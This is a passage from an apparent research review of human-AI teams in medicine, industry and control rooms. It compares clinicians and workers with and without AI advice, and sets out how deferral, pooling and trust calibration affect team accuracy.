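Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on the cases from the two trials by Goh and colleagues. On the diagnostic cases it scored 97%, which was not clearly better than GPT-4's 92%. On the patient care cases its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which rewarded length and did not penalize wrong answers, and from the use of different graders for the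 new answers. But the gain is so large that the tie between GPT-4 and the physicians using it probably does not hold for later models.

No physicians worked with o1 in these experiments, so the paper compares AI with humans and is not evidence about teams. The physicians and the model also saw only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide which patients need care first and where to send them, which does not always require the exact diagnosis. They conclude that hospitals urgently need trials with real patients.

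### Evidence from live clinics

None of the three trials of physicians with GPT-4 involved live patients. In a written case, somebody has already asked the questions, examined the patient and left out most of what does not matter. A doctor in a clinic has to do all this before consulting a language model, and the model's advice will be worse if the doctor overlooks an important symptom. Scores on written cases may therefore overstate how well doctors working with AI would diagnose in practice.

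Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and appraised nine primary studies, none of which tested a language model in a live clinic. The selection was not exhaustive and left out both the trial of patient care decisions and the one by Everett and colleagues, so it could also have missed a study run in a live clinic.

There is more evidence from live care for AI that detects abnormalities in images. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. In a stroke care trial, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the team brought treatment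 forward by about 11 minutes.

Live use can also reveal that a system performs poorly, though the people using it may not notice. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to notice these error rates.

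### When the advice is wrong

Several experiments described by Sánchez measured what doctors do when the AI makes a mistake. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

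Another experiment tested errors of omission, in which the AI gives no alert. Ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that no cancer was there.

Such losses can coexist with an overall gain like MASAI's because real systems are wrong less often than the ones in these experiments. Suppose an AI fails to mark one cancer in eight, and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers drops by 32 points, as in the British experiment. Sensitivity across all cancers would then fall by four points. The team would still detect more cancers than radiologists alone if the AI's marks on the other cancers raised overall sensitivity by more than four points. That net gain would shrink, and could become a loss, if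 the AI became less reliable, for example on images unlike those it was trained on.

Training may not be enough to prevent these errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six written cases. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

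The same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who get used to AI might also become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced detection software. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors there, looking only at examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

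Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter because a missed adenoma can become cancer.

The study cannot establish that the software caused the drop, because it was retrospective and did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients whom doctors examined without the software after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients in ways the analysis did not account for. A seasonal change or a general decline over those months could also have contributed. A comparison with centres that did not introduce AI would have helped rule these out.

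Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may only have searched less carefully out of habit, which a reminder might correct. A loss of skill in recognising adenomas would take longer to repair. Three months of data cannot show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez treats it as an early signal, and found no other study that tested directly for a loss of skill. Such a loss would matter most where a system may suddenly stop working and people have to carry on without it.

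### Which comparison each study supports

The table sorts the main studies by the three comparisons. A dash means that the study did not make the comparison.

| Study | Team against human | Team against AI | AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, breast screening | Team better | – | – |
| PRAIM, breast screening | Team better after adjustment | – | – |
| Colonoscopy trial, 685 patients | Team better | – | – |
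| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | No clear difference | AI better | AI better |
| GPT-4 trial, patient care decisions | Team better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | Team better | No clear difference | AI scored higher |
| NHS study, past mammograms | – | – | AI more sensitive, slightly less specific |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency triage | – | – | AI better |

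The Polish study and the experiments with planted errors do not fit in any column. The Polish study compares doctors working alone before and after they had access to AI, and the experiments compare a team that gets good advice with a team that gets bad advice.

None of these studies demonstrates synergy. Only the three GPT-4 trials compared a team with the AI alone, and they used written cases and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. MASAI, PRAIM and the colonoscopy trial did not measure the AI alone, and the NHS and Brodeur studies did not test doctors working with AI. The first column matters most to a hospital that will keep a doctor in charge regardless of how well the AI performs, and the evidence there is good for detection in images. A hospital deciding whether a doctor should review every AI diagnosis needs the second column, where the evidence comes from only 212 clinicians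 and 11 different written cases.

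## Do workers using AI do better in factories and logistics?

Industrial workers using AI sometimes do better than the AI alone and sometimes worse, and few studies have measured how they would do without AI. Inspectors at a Siemens factory did slightly better than their AI when it marked the likely location of a fault, but much worse than the AI when it gave only a score. At spare-parts retailers, merchants who overrode software lowered profits in one experiment and raised them in another. In a simulated chemical plant, operators, most of them students, dealt with simple faults much faster with AI, but AI made no clear difference when they faced many alarms at once.

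### Inspecting circuit boards

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). The workers knew the products and had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from images, or about ten seconds a board. Of the 200 boards, 28 were defective.

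An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but didn't say how accurate it was. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that the AI flagged as abnormal.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
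|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts that workers overrode | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts that workers overrode | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved, so the 172 sound boards don't dominate the result. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow inspection, since both groups took about five seconds a board.

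The AI's scores imply that it misjudged five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. On average, workers who saw only the score corrected about four of those mistakes but overrode about 13 correct verdicts, so they made about 13 errors, compared with five for the AI alone. Workers with the heatmap corrected nearly all five mistakes, overrode fewer than three correct verdicts, and made about three errors.

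So the score-only group was fairly good at catching the AI's mistakes but lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, much like the clinicians in the four data sets without synergy. An inspector who sees only a low score knows that something may be wrong with a board but not where to look. A heatmap marks the suspect component, so the inspector can check it in a second or two.

The heatmap result does not establish synergy, even though 73% of the workers in that group beat the AI. No group inspected the boards without AI, so these experienced workers might have scored 85% or 97% by themselves. The group's lead over the AI was also only 0.7 points, and it came from fewer false alarms. On missed defects, which Senoner and colleagues consider the more serious error, the workers did no better than the AI, and both missed about two of the 28 defective boards.

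The benefit of the heatmap did not depend on factory experience. When the researchers repeated the task with online workers, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. In a similar experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. However, radiologists with the heatmap overrode 50.8% of the AI's wrong answers, while those without it overrode 57.7%. The heatmap seems to have made them more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the factory workers' improvement at telling good advice from bad may not carry over to harder images.

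### Overriding packing and stocking software

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to a presentation summarising the study by Christina Imdahl, a researcher, about three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer.

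Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer finds a better solution using information the software lacks, such as that a coat will squash into a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't carry out a complicated arrangement and uses a bigger box instead. The best plan in theory may therefore be a bad instruction for someone packing quickly.

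To deal with this, the researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then adjusted the software's instructions for those packages in advance. They tested the new version by randomly assigning orders to it or to the original. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary by Van Mieghem, a co-author.

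For the packages the model had picked out, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimate that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The experiment is good evidence that software works better when it allows for what its users will do. But because it compared two versions of the software, both with people doing the packing, it does not measure how much packers gain from having the software at all.

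Overrides are easier to evaluate in stocking decisions because the retailer can compare profits with and without them. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines gains and losses. Merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may have heard from customers or suppliers about demand. For an old part, the tool has years of data, so a merchant who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong.

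*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the model when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that differed from the company's.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with running the software without them. These merchants changed the demand forecast that the algorithm used to decide what to stock, whereas merchants in the 2020 experiment overrode the tool's decisions.

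This difference could explain the change of sign. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise, but software is better at calculating how much to stock in response. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the software, and only a trial that randomly assigned merchants to change either the forecast or the final decision would show whether this explanation is right. Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits, which makes sense if running out of an expensive part costs more than overstocking a cheap one.

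Some bad overrides follow a pattern. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, store managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. In two field experiments with around 700,000 products, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied price changes that staff made by hand at one of Europe's largest e-commerce companies. Some changes helped the company and others harmed it, and an algorithm could predict which. A firm that can make such predictions can block the overrides that are likely to lose money and allow the rest.

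Companies also keep people in charge because they fear spectacular mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that put a textbook on sale for $23 million, and a failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who prevents one such error may make up for many poor overrides. An experiment in which no such error occurs will not measure this benefit.

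Workers' beliefs about AI can also change their output. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail distribution warehouse where productivity was 17.9% higher on average when workers believed an algorithm had set their workload. A company that compares output before and after it installs AI could mistake this effect for the value of the AI's advice.

### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

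Control-room operators watch a plant that mostly runs itself. When an alarm sounds, they have a few minutes to diagnose the fault. This is probably the industrial job closest to military watch-keeping, such as monitoring a radar screen.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the volunteers equally into four groups and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had basic controls and paper procedures. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same tools as the third plus an AI decision-support system. Comparing the last two groups isolates what the AI added to a well-equipped control room.

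Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) explain how the AI worked in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* and compare what appear to be the same two groups. A probabilistic model of the plant detected the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and recommended a range for each setting. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then proposed an exact value, which the system used only if it fell within the model's range. For example, when a tank's automatic pressure control failed, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second component proposed 5.6. The operator saw the diagnosis, the likely consequences and a short list of steps.

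Each volunteer faced three faults. The table shows average times, in seconds from the start of each fault, for the groups with and without AI.

| Fault | What the researchers timed | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Taking manual control | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| | Correcting the nitrogen flow | 339 | 259 | No |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Taking manual control | 267 | 63 | Yes |
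| | Switching to the backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Reactor cooling fails, with many alarms | Taking manual control | 190 | 117 | No |
| | Holding the temperature before it spiked | 788 | 680 | No |

The AI saved the operators minutes on the first two faults. When the nitrogen supply failed, operators with AI also set the pump more accurately and the plant ended up in a safer state. But the AI did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults.

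The cooling failure was the hardest fault and the one most like an emergency. The operators could not repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant fixed it. Amazu and colleagues explain that the last row of the table measures how long the operators held out during this fault, so longer is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list it as a response time, which would make 680 seconds look better than 788. The group with AI did slightly worse, though that could be due to chance.

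The alarm filter, which came without AI advice, seems to have helped operators more during the cooling failure. Those with the filter lasted longer than those without it (p = 0.002) and made fewer errors (p = 0.034), although their settings were less accurate. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on these two groups, so one or two should be significant by chance alone. Still, an operator facing dozens of alarms plausibly benefits more from having fewer of them than from having another panel to read.

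Operators with AI also seem to have followed the plant less closely. During the faults, the researchers asked both groups about the plant's current state and what would happen next. The group with AI scored lower overall, and on monitoring in particular. In a questionnaire after each fault, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, so the operators with AI may not have noticed that they were paying less attention.

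An operator who has lost track of the plant is badly placed to take over if the AI gives wrong advice, and this experiment did not test that situation. It also included only faults that the researchers had in mind when they built the AI, so it did not measure how much the AI helps with problems they had not foreseen.

The evidence that AI made the work easier is weak. The two groups' overall workload scores did not differ significantly, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their abstract that the system can reduce cognitive workload. Of the six workload components, only frustration was lower with AI. The volunteers' average age was 25, and professional operators who know the common faults by heart might save less time with the advice than these students did.

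Mietkiewicz and colleagues also summarise two studies of nuclear plant operation. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) found that graduate students acting as operators decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental workload when software helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event. Kang and Lee (2022) tested a system that guides operators through simulated emergencies and found that it shortened response times and reduced workload compared with traditional procedures. Both systems followed fixed rules, which are hard to apply when the situation is uncertain. Neither study measured how well operators understood what was happening.

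AI can also monitor control-room operators. Amazu and colleagues trained a model to predict from the simulator's logs whether an operator would fail. It was right in 89.5% of cases, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but alarms also multiply when an operator is already failing, so some of the predictions may have come too late to help.

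### Frequent tasks and rare disasters

People in these jobs do the same thing many times, and somebody can score the results. A packer whose items do not fit the box finds out at once, an operator sees within minutes whether the pressure is recovering, and a retailer can check its orders against sales. Mistakes usually do little enough harm that people can correct them and learn from them. These conditions may be missing in war, and the methods that worked best in industry depend on them. Sun's team and Huelden's team could predict what people would do, or how well they would do it, only because their companies had records of many similar decisions.

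Few of the studies compared workers using AI with the AI alone. Senoner and colleagues did, as did the two spare-parts experiments. Amazu and colleagues did not, although their simulator made it easy to let the AI carry out its own recommendations and see whether the plant recovered. In their study, operators with AI took an average of 107 seconds to switch to manual control when the pressure system failed. Nobody knows how much of that time they spent on useful checks and how much was delay.

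Other research tests the AI without workers. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* evaluates models for detecting defects in images and machine faults from sound, and leaves combining them with human experts to future work.

The evidence is weakest on rare, severe events. Senoner's 48 workers made 9,600 judgements, but all of them concerned the same 200 boards and the same five AI errors. One board in seven was defective, so the workers were often reminded to look carefully. The experiment cannot show whether an inspector who sees one dangerous fault a year would still override an AI that had passed a faulty board as sound. The same problem applies to control rooms, where the stakes are higher. Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion as one of the major accidents that faulty procedures, or operators' faulty use of them,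 have led to, but the worst possible outcome in the simulator was a failed exercise.

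## How does dividing the work produce gains?

A human-AI team can gain accuracy by giving each case, or each step of a case, to whichever partner does it better. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people instead had to judge the AI's advice on every case. The table shows four ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
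| Sorting by AI score | The AI scores each case, and people spend more time on the high-scoring ones | Risky cases get higher scores |
| Deferral | The AI decides some cases alone, and a rule sends the rest to a person | The rule can tell where the person is likelier to be right |
| Pooling | The human and the AI answer separately, and a formula combines their answers | They make different mistakes |
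| Generating and selecting | One partner proposes options and the other chooses | A good option is on the list, and the selector recognises it |

The MASAI trial used AI to sort mammograms, and the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each one. People still make every decision under this arrangement, so its main benefit is directing their attention to where it is most useful.

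### The deferral rule

Deferral sends a case to a person when:

expected cost of human error + cost of the person's time < expected cost of AI error

The expected harm from error is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 80 are easy and 20 are hard.

| Who decides | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98% | 60% | 90.4 |
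| Human alone | 90% | 85% | 89.0 |
| AI takes easy cases, human takes hard ones | 98% | 85% | 95.4 |
| Same, but a quarter of each kind goes to the wrong partner | 96% | 79% | 92.6 |

When a person takes over a hard case from the AI, the chance of a mistake falls from 40% to 15%. Under the rule, the person gets the case if their time is worth less than a quarter of the harm a mistake would do. Easy cases always stay with the AI, because it makes fewer mistakes on them than the person would and takes none of the person's time.

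The rule needs confidence scores that match the AI's actual accuracy, or enough past cases to work out how the scores relate to accuracy. If the AI reports 95% confidence on hard cases that it gets right only 60% of the time, the rule will leave those cases with the AI. The scores can be imperfect, since routing in the example beats the AI alone as long as it sends fewer than 44% of each kind of case to the wrong partner.

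The person and the AI must also make different errors. The example works because the person is good at the cases that are hard for the AI. If the person were right on only 55% of those cases, there would be no reason to send the person any of them.

Deferral can also save a lot of human work. Suppose the cautious user from the first section, with a switch rate of 50% and a hold rate of 80%, reviewed all 100 cases with the AI's advice. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent within each kind of case, the team would get about 92.2 right. The imperfect routing in the last row gets slightly more right, and the person handles only 35 cases.

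### Deferral in medical imaging

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a version of deferral called decision referral. Their AI gave each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. It classed those scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious. The rest went to a radiologist, who did not see the AI's opinion.

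The researchers tested decision referral on past examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. The radiologist's sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 93.4%. The AI alone scored lower on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral scored higher than either, at 89.8% and 94.3%, and the AI cleared 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist. The AI could still improve the result despite being less accurate overall because it decided only the cases where it was confident, and on those it was more accurate than the radiologists.

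Moving the thresholds changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms. One setting raised sensitivity to 93.3% but lowered specificity to 91.0%, while another gave 86.8% sensitivity and 95.9% specificity.

The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not measure what happens to cancers that both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict. In the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the safety-net alerts, although many of the rejected alerts may have been false. Vara, which makes the PRAIM software, funded the simulation and employed several of its authors.

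Google's CoDoC system learns from past cases when to defer to clinicians, instead of relying on two thresholds chosen in advance. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis, so a hospital can add it to a commercial AI product without changing the product. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians were right more often at each score, smooths the estimates because cancers are rare, and defers at the scores where the clinicians did better.

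The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. With the usual two readers handling the cases it deferred, CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%. The two readers without AI had 67.6% and 96.1%, and the AI alone had 64.9% and 93.9%. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although these specificities imply closer to 20%. CoDoC also cut the number of human readings by about two-thirds.

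Dvijotham and colleagues also tested deferral with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. False positives fell by 5% to 15% with three of them, but no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two. A score is useful for deferral only if the cases where clinicians do better tend to have similar scores.

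Researchers have since applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

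These results do not show how deferral would work in a clinic, and Google DeepMind (2023) called CoDoC's medical settings hypothetical. The British and German radiologists had made their decisions while reading an ordinary mix of examinations. A radiologist who receives only the cases where an AI's prediction is uncertain might read them more carefully, or tire sooner.

### Assigning cases or sharing them

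Deferral hides the AI's opinion from the person, which seems wasteful because more information should improve decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists.

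The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates did move 18% closer to the AI's, but this made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. If full weight is 1, they gave the AI's evidence about 0.26 and their own 0.88. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

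Because of the second mistake, even an unsure AI can make a radiologist more confident for no good reason. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI also estimates 40%, based on the same shadow. If it has detected nothing the radiologist missed, the chance is still 40%. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as separate evidence and gave both full weight would arrive at 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the result would be about 53%.

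The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases went to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction, and few went to a radiologist who could. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists who could see the prediction, so better training might change the conclusion.

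The experiment used a 2019 algorithm, and radiologists may learn to use a system differently when they work with it for longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studies radiologists who use AI to look for blood clots in the lungs of real patients. How often they agreed with the AI changed over time, and differences between radiologists persisted.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) experimentally tested different ways of dividing the work. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the AI. The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI confidence. If people who see "95% likely to be true" are right only 90% of the time, for example, it is better to let the AI decide those statements.

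People did worse than the AI on the cases where the AI was confident. The best design therefore let the AI decide those cases and sent the rest to people along with its assessment. Hiding the assessment made no detectable difference, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

However, showing people the AI's assessment made them significantly more accurate when they had to make every decision, as rules on human oversight may require in the military. A simplified assessment with three levels worked about as well as the exact probability. The case for hiding the AI's assessment from people is therefore much weaker where the AI is not allowed to decide anything alone.

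### When people choose what to delegate

Software assigns the cases in the designs above, but in everyday use people often decide what to hand to an AI. To do this well, they need to know where the AI performs better than they do.

The fact-checking experiment gives some reason for doubt, because its participants gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement. Overconfident people would probably keep too many cases for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite related findings that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from AI, whereas experience did not reliably predict who would gain. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in these experiments chose which cases to delegate.

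A lack of information can cause the same problem. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) models people who sort cases into categories by the features they can see, then decide for each category whether to delegate it. They cannot tell apart cases in the same category, even if the AI does much better on some than on others. In the invented example, a person who cannot tell easy cases from hard ones can do no better than hand over all 100, which gives 90.4.

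How people delegate also affects which improvements to the AI are worth making. If users keep all the hard cases, raising the AI's accuracy on them from 60% to 80% adds nothing to the team's score, while raising its accuracy on easy cases by one point adds 0.8 points.

Participants in the image experiment by Hemmer and colleagues did not have to know their own weaknesses, because the AI did the assigning.

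### Pooling separate judgements

Pooling human and AI answers also spares people from having to judge the AI's advice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases.

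Each physician and each model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. The first diagnosis on a list received one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate that physician or model had been on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis. If a physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and an equally weighted model lists heart failure and then asthma, heart failure ranks first with 1.5 points.

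One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, so physicians could supply the missing answer in at least 10% of all cases.

Pooling works because partners are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models did so more often, so a second model is a less useful check on the first than a physician would be. Pooling loses this advantage if one partner sees the other's answer before giving its own, as in the Everett trial, where the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses.

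The gain would probably be smaller in a clinic. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, so common and straightforward illnesses were underrepresented. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound. The models are also old, and newer ones may leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

Pooling takes more human time than deferral, because a person has to work on every case. Zöller and colleagues suggest reducing this time by having one physician and a group of models answer first, and adding a second physician only if they disagree or the first physician is unsure. This approach would miss mistakes that the first physician and the models share.

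### One partner proposes and the other chooses

An AI can also list options for a person to choose from, as military planning software does when it drafts courses of action. For tasks with a right answer, the team's accuracy is the share of cases where that answer is on the list, multiplied by how often the person then picks it. If the answer is on the list in 95% of cases and the person picks it in 90% of those, the team is right 85.5% of the time. The team then beats the AI alone only if the AI's top-ranked option is right less than 85.5% of the time.

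The list also limits the accuracy of a person who only chooses from it. In the data from Zöller and colleagues, the best model's list contained the right diagnosis in 66% of cases, so a physician could do better than 66% only by adding diagnoses of their own. Zöller and colleagues propose giving physicians such lists but did not test whether physicians would choose well from them.

### When the AI is better at everything

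Dividing the cases doesn't improve accuracy if the AI is at least as good as the person on every kind of case. If the AI in the invented example improved from 60% to 90% on hard cases, it would get 96.4 right alone, and sending hard cases to a person would lower the score. Pooling could still help, but only if the person's mistakes differed enough from the AI's.

AI progress is making this situation more common. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues cited a review of breast screening in which 94% of AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have since estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their experiment. The best design would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes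 that people would respond to the new model's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's.

The main reply is that people may have information the AI lacks. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists became more accurate when they could read the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Privacy law and practical obstacles make such records hard for developers to obtain. The fact-checkers had no comparable advantage because they were untrained and judged statements from a public database. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not apply to experts with private information.

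People may add something to an algorithm's predictions even without extra information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding groups of cases in which human judgement improves on an algorithm, and applies it to radiologists and eight leading X-ray models. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so the comparison gives a lower limit on what they could contribute in practice.

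A person's information advantage over an AI can disappear once somebody gives the AI the same records, as researchers did when they tested o1 on emergency patients. The advantage is more likely to last when the information isn't written down or arrives too late to enter into the system.

Deferral, in which the AI sends people only the cases it is unsure about, is poorly suited to using knowledge that people have and the AI lacks. Suppose an AI is correctly certain that a vehicle is a military truck, but an analyst has just heard by radio that it is carrying wounded civilians. Under deferral, the analyst would never see this case. To use what the analyst knows, the team would have to let people see the confident cases too, which would lose much of the time deferral saves.

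## What makes people follow good advice and reject bad advice?

People get better at judging an AI's advice when they can check it easily or learn from experience where the AI fails. Many popular remedies help with neither and only raise or lower the amount of advice people accept, whether it is right or wrong. Good judgement matters most where rules on human oversight require a person to make every decision, because none can be left to the AI.

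Adding the switch rate to the hold rate shows whether an intervention has improved judgement. Someone who accepts 30% of all contrary advice, right or wrong, has a switch rate of 30% and a hold rate of 70%, which add up to 100%. If this person accepts 60% with a new display, the rates become 60% and 40%, and the sum is still 100%. The sum exceeds 100% only when people accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. It was 101.5% in Schemmer's hotel-review experiment and 171% in the spinal X-ray data.

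### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. When the automation gives advice, misuse lowers the hold rate and disuse lowers the switch rate.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 carries a missile, and an alarm detects 99% of such vehicles but also goes off for 2% of the others. Among 1,000 vehicles, it will go off about 21 times, and 20 of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is reacting sensibly to its record, but will also ignore the one real warning.

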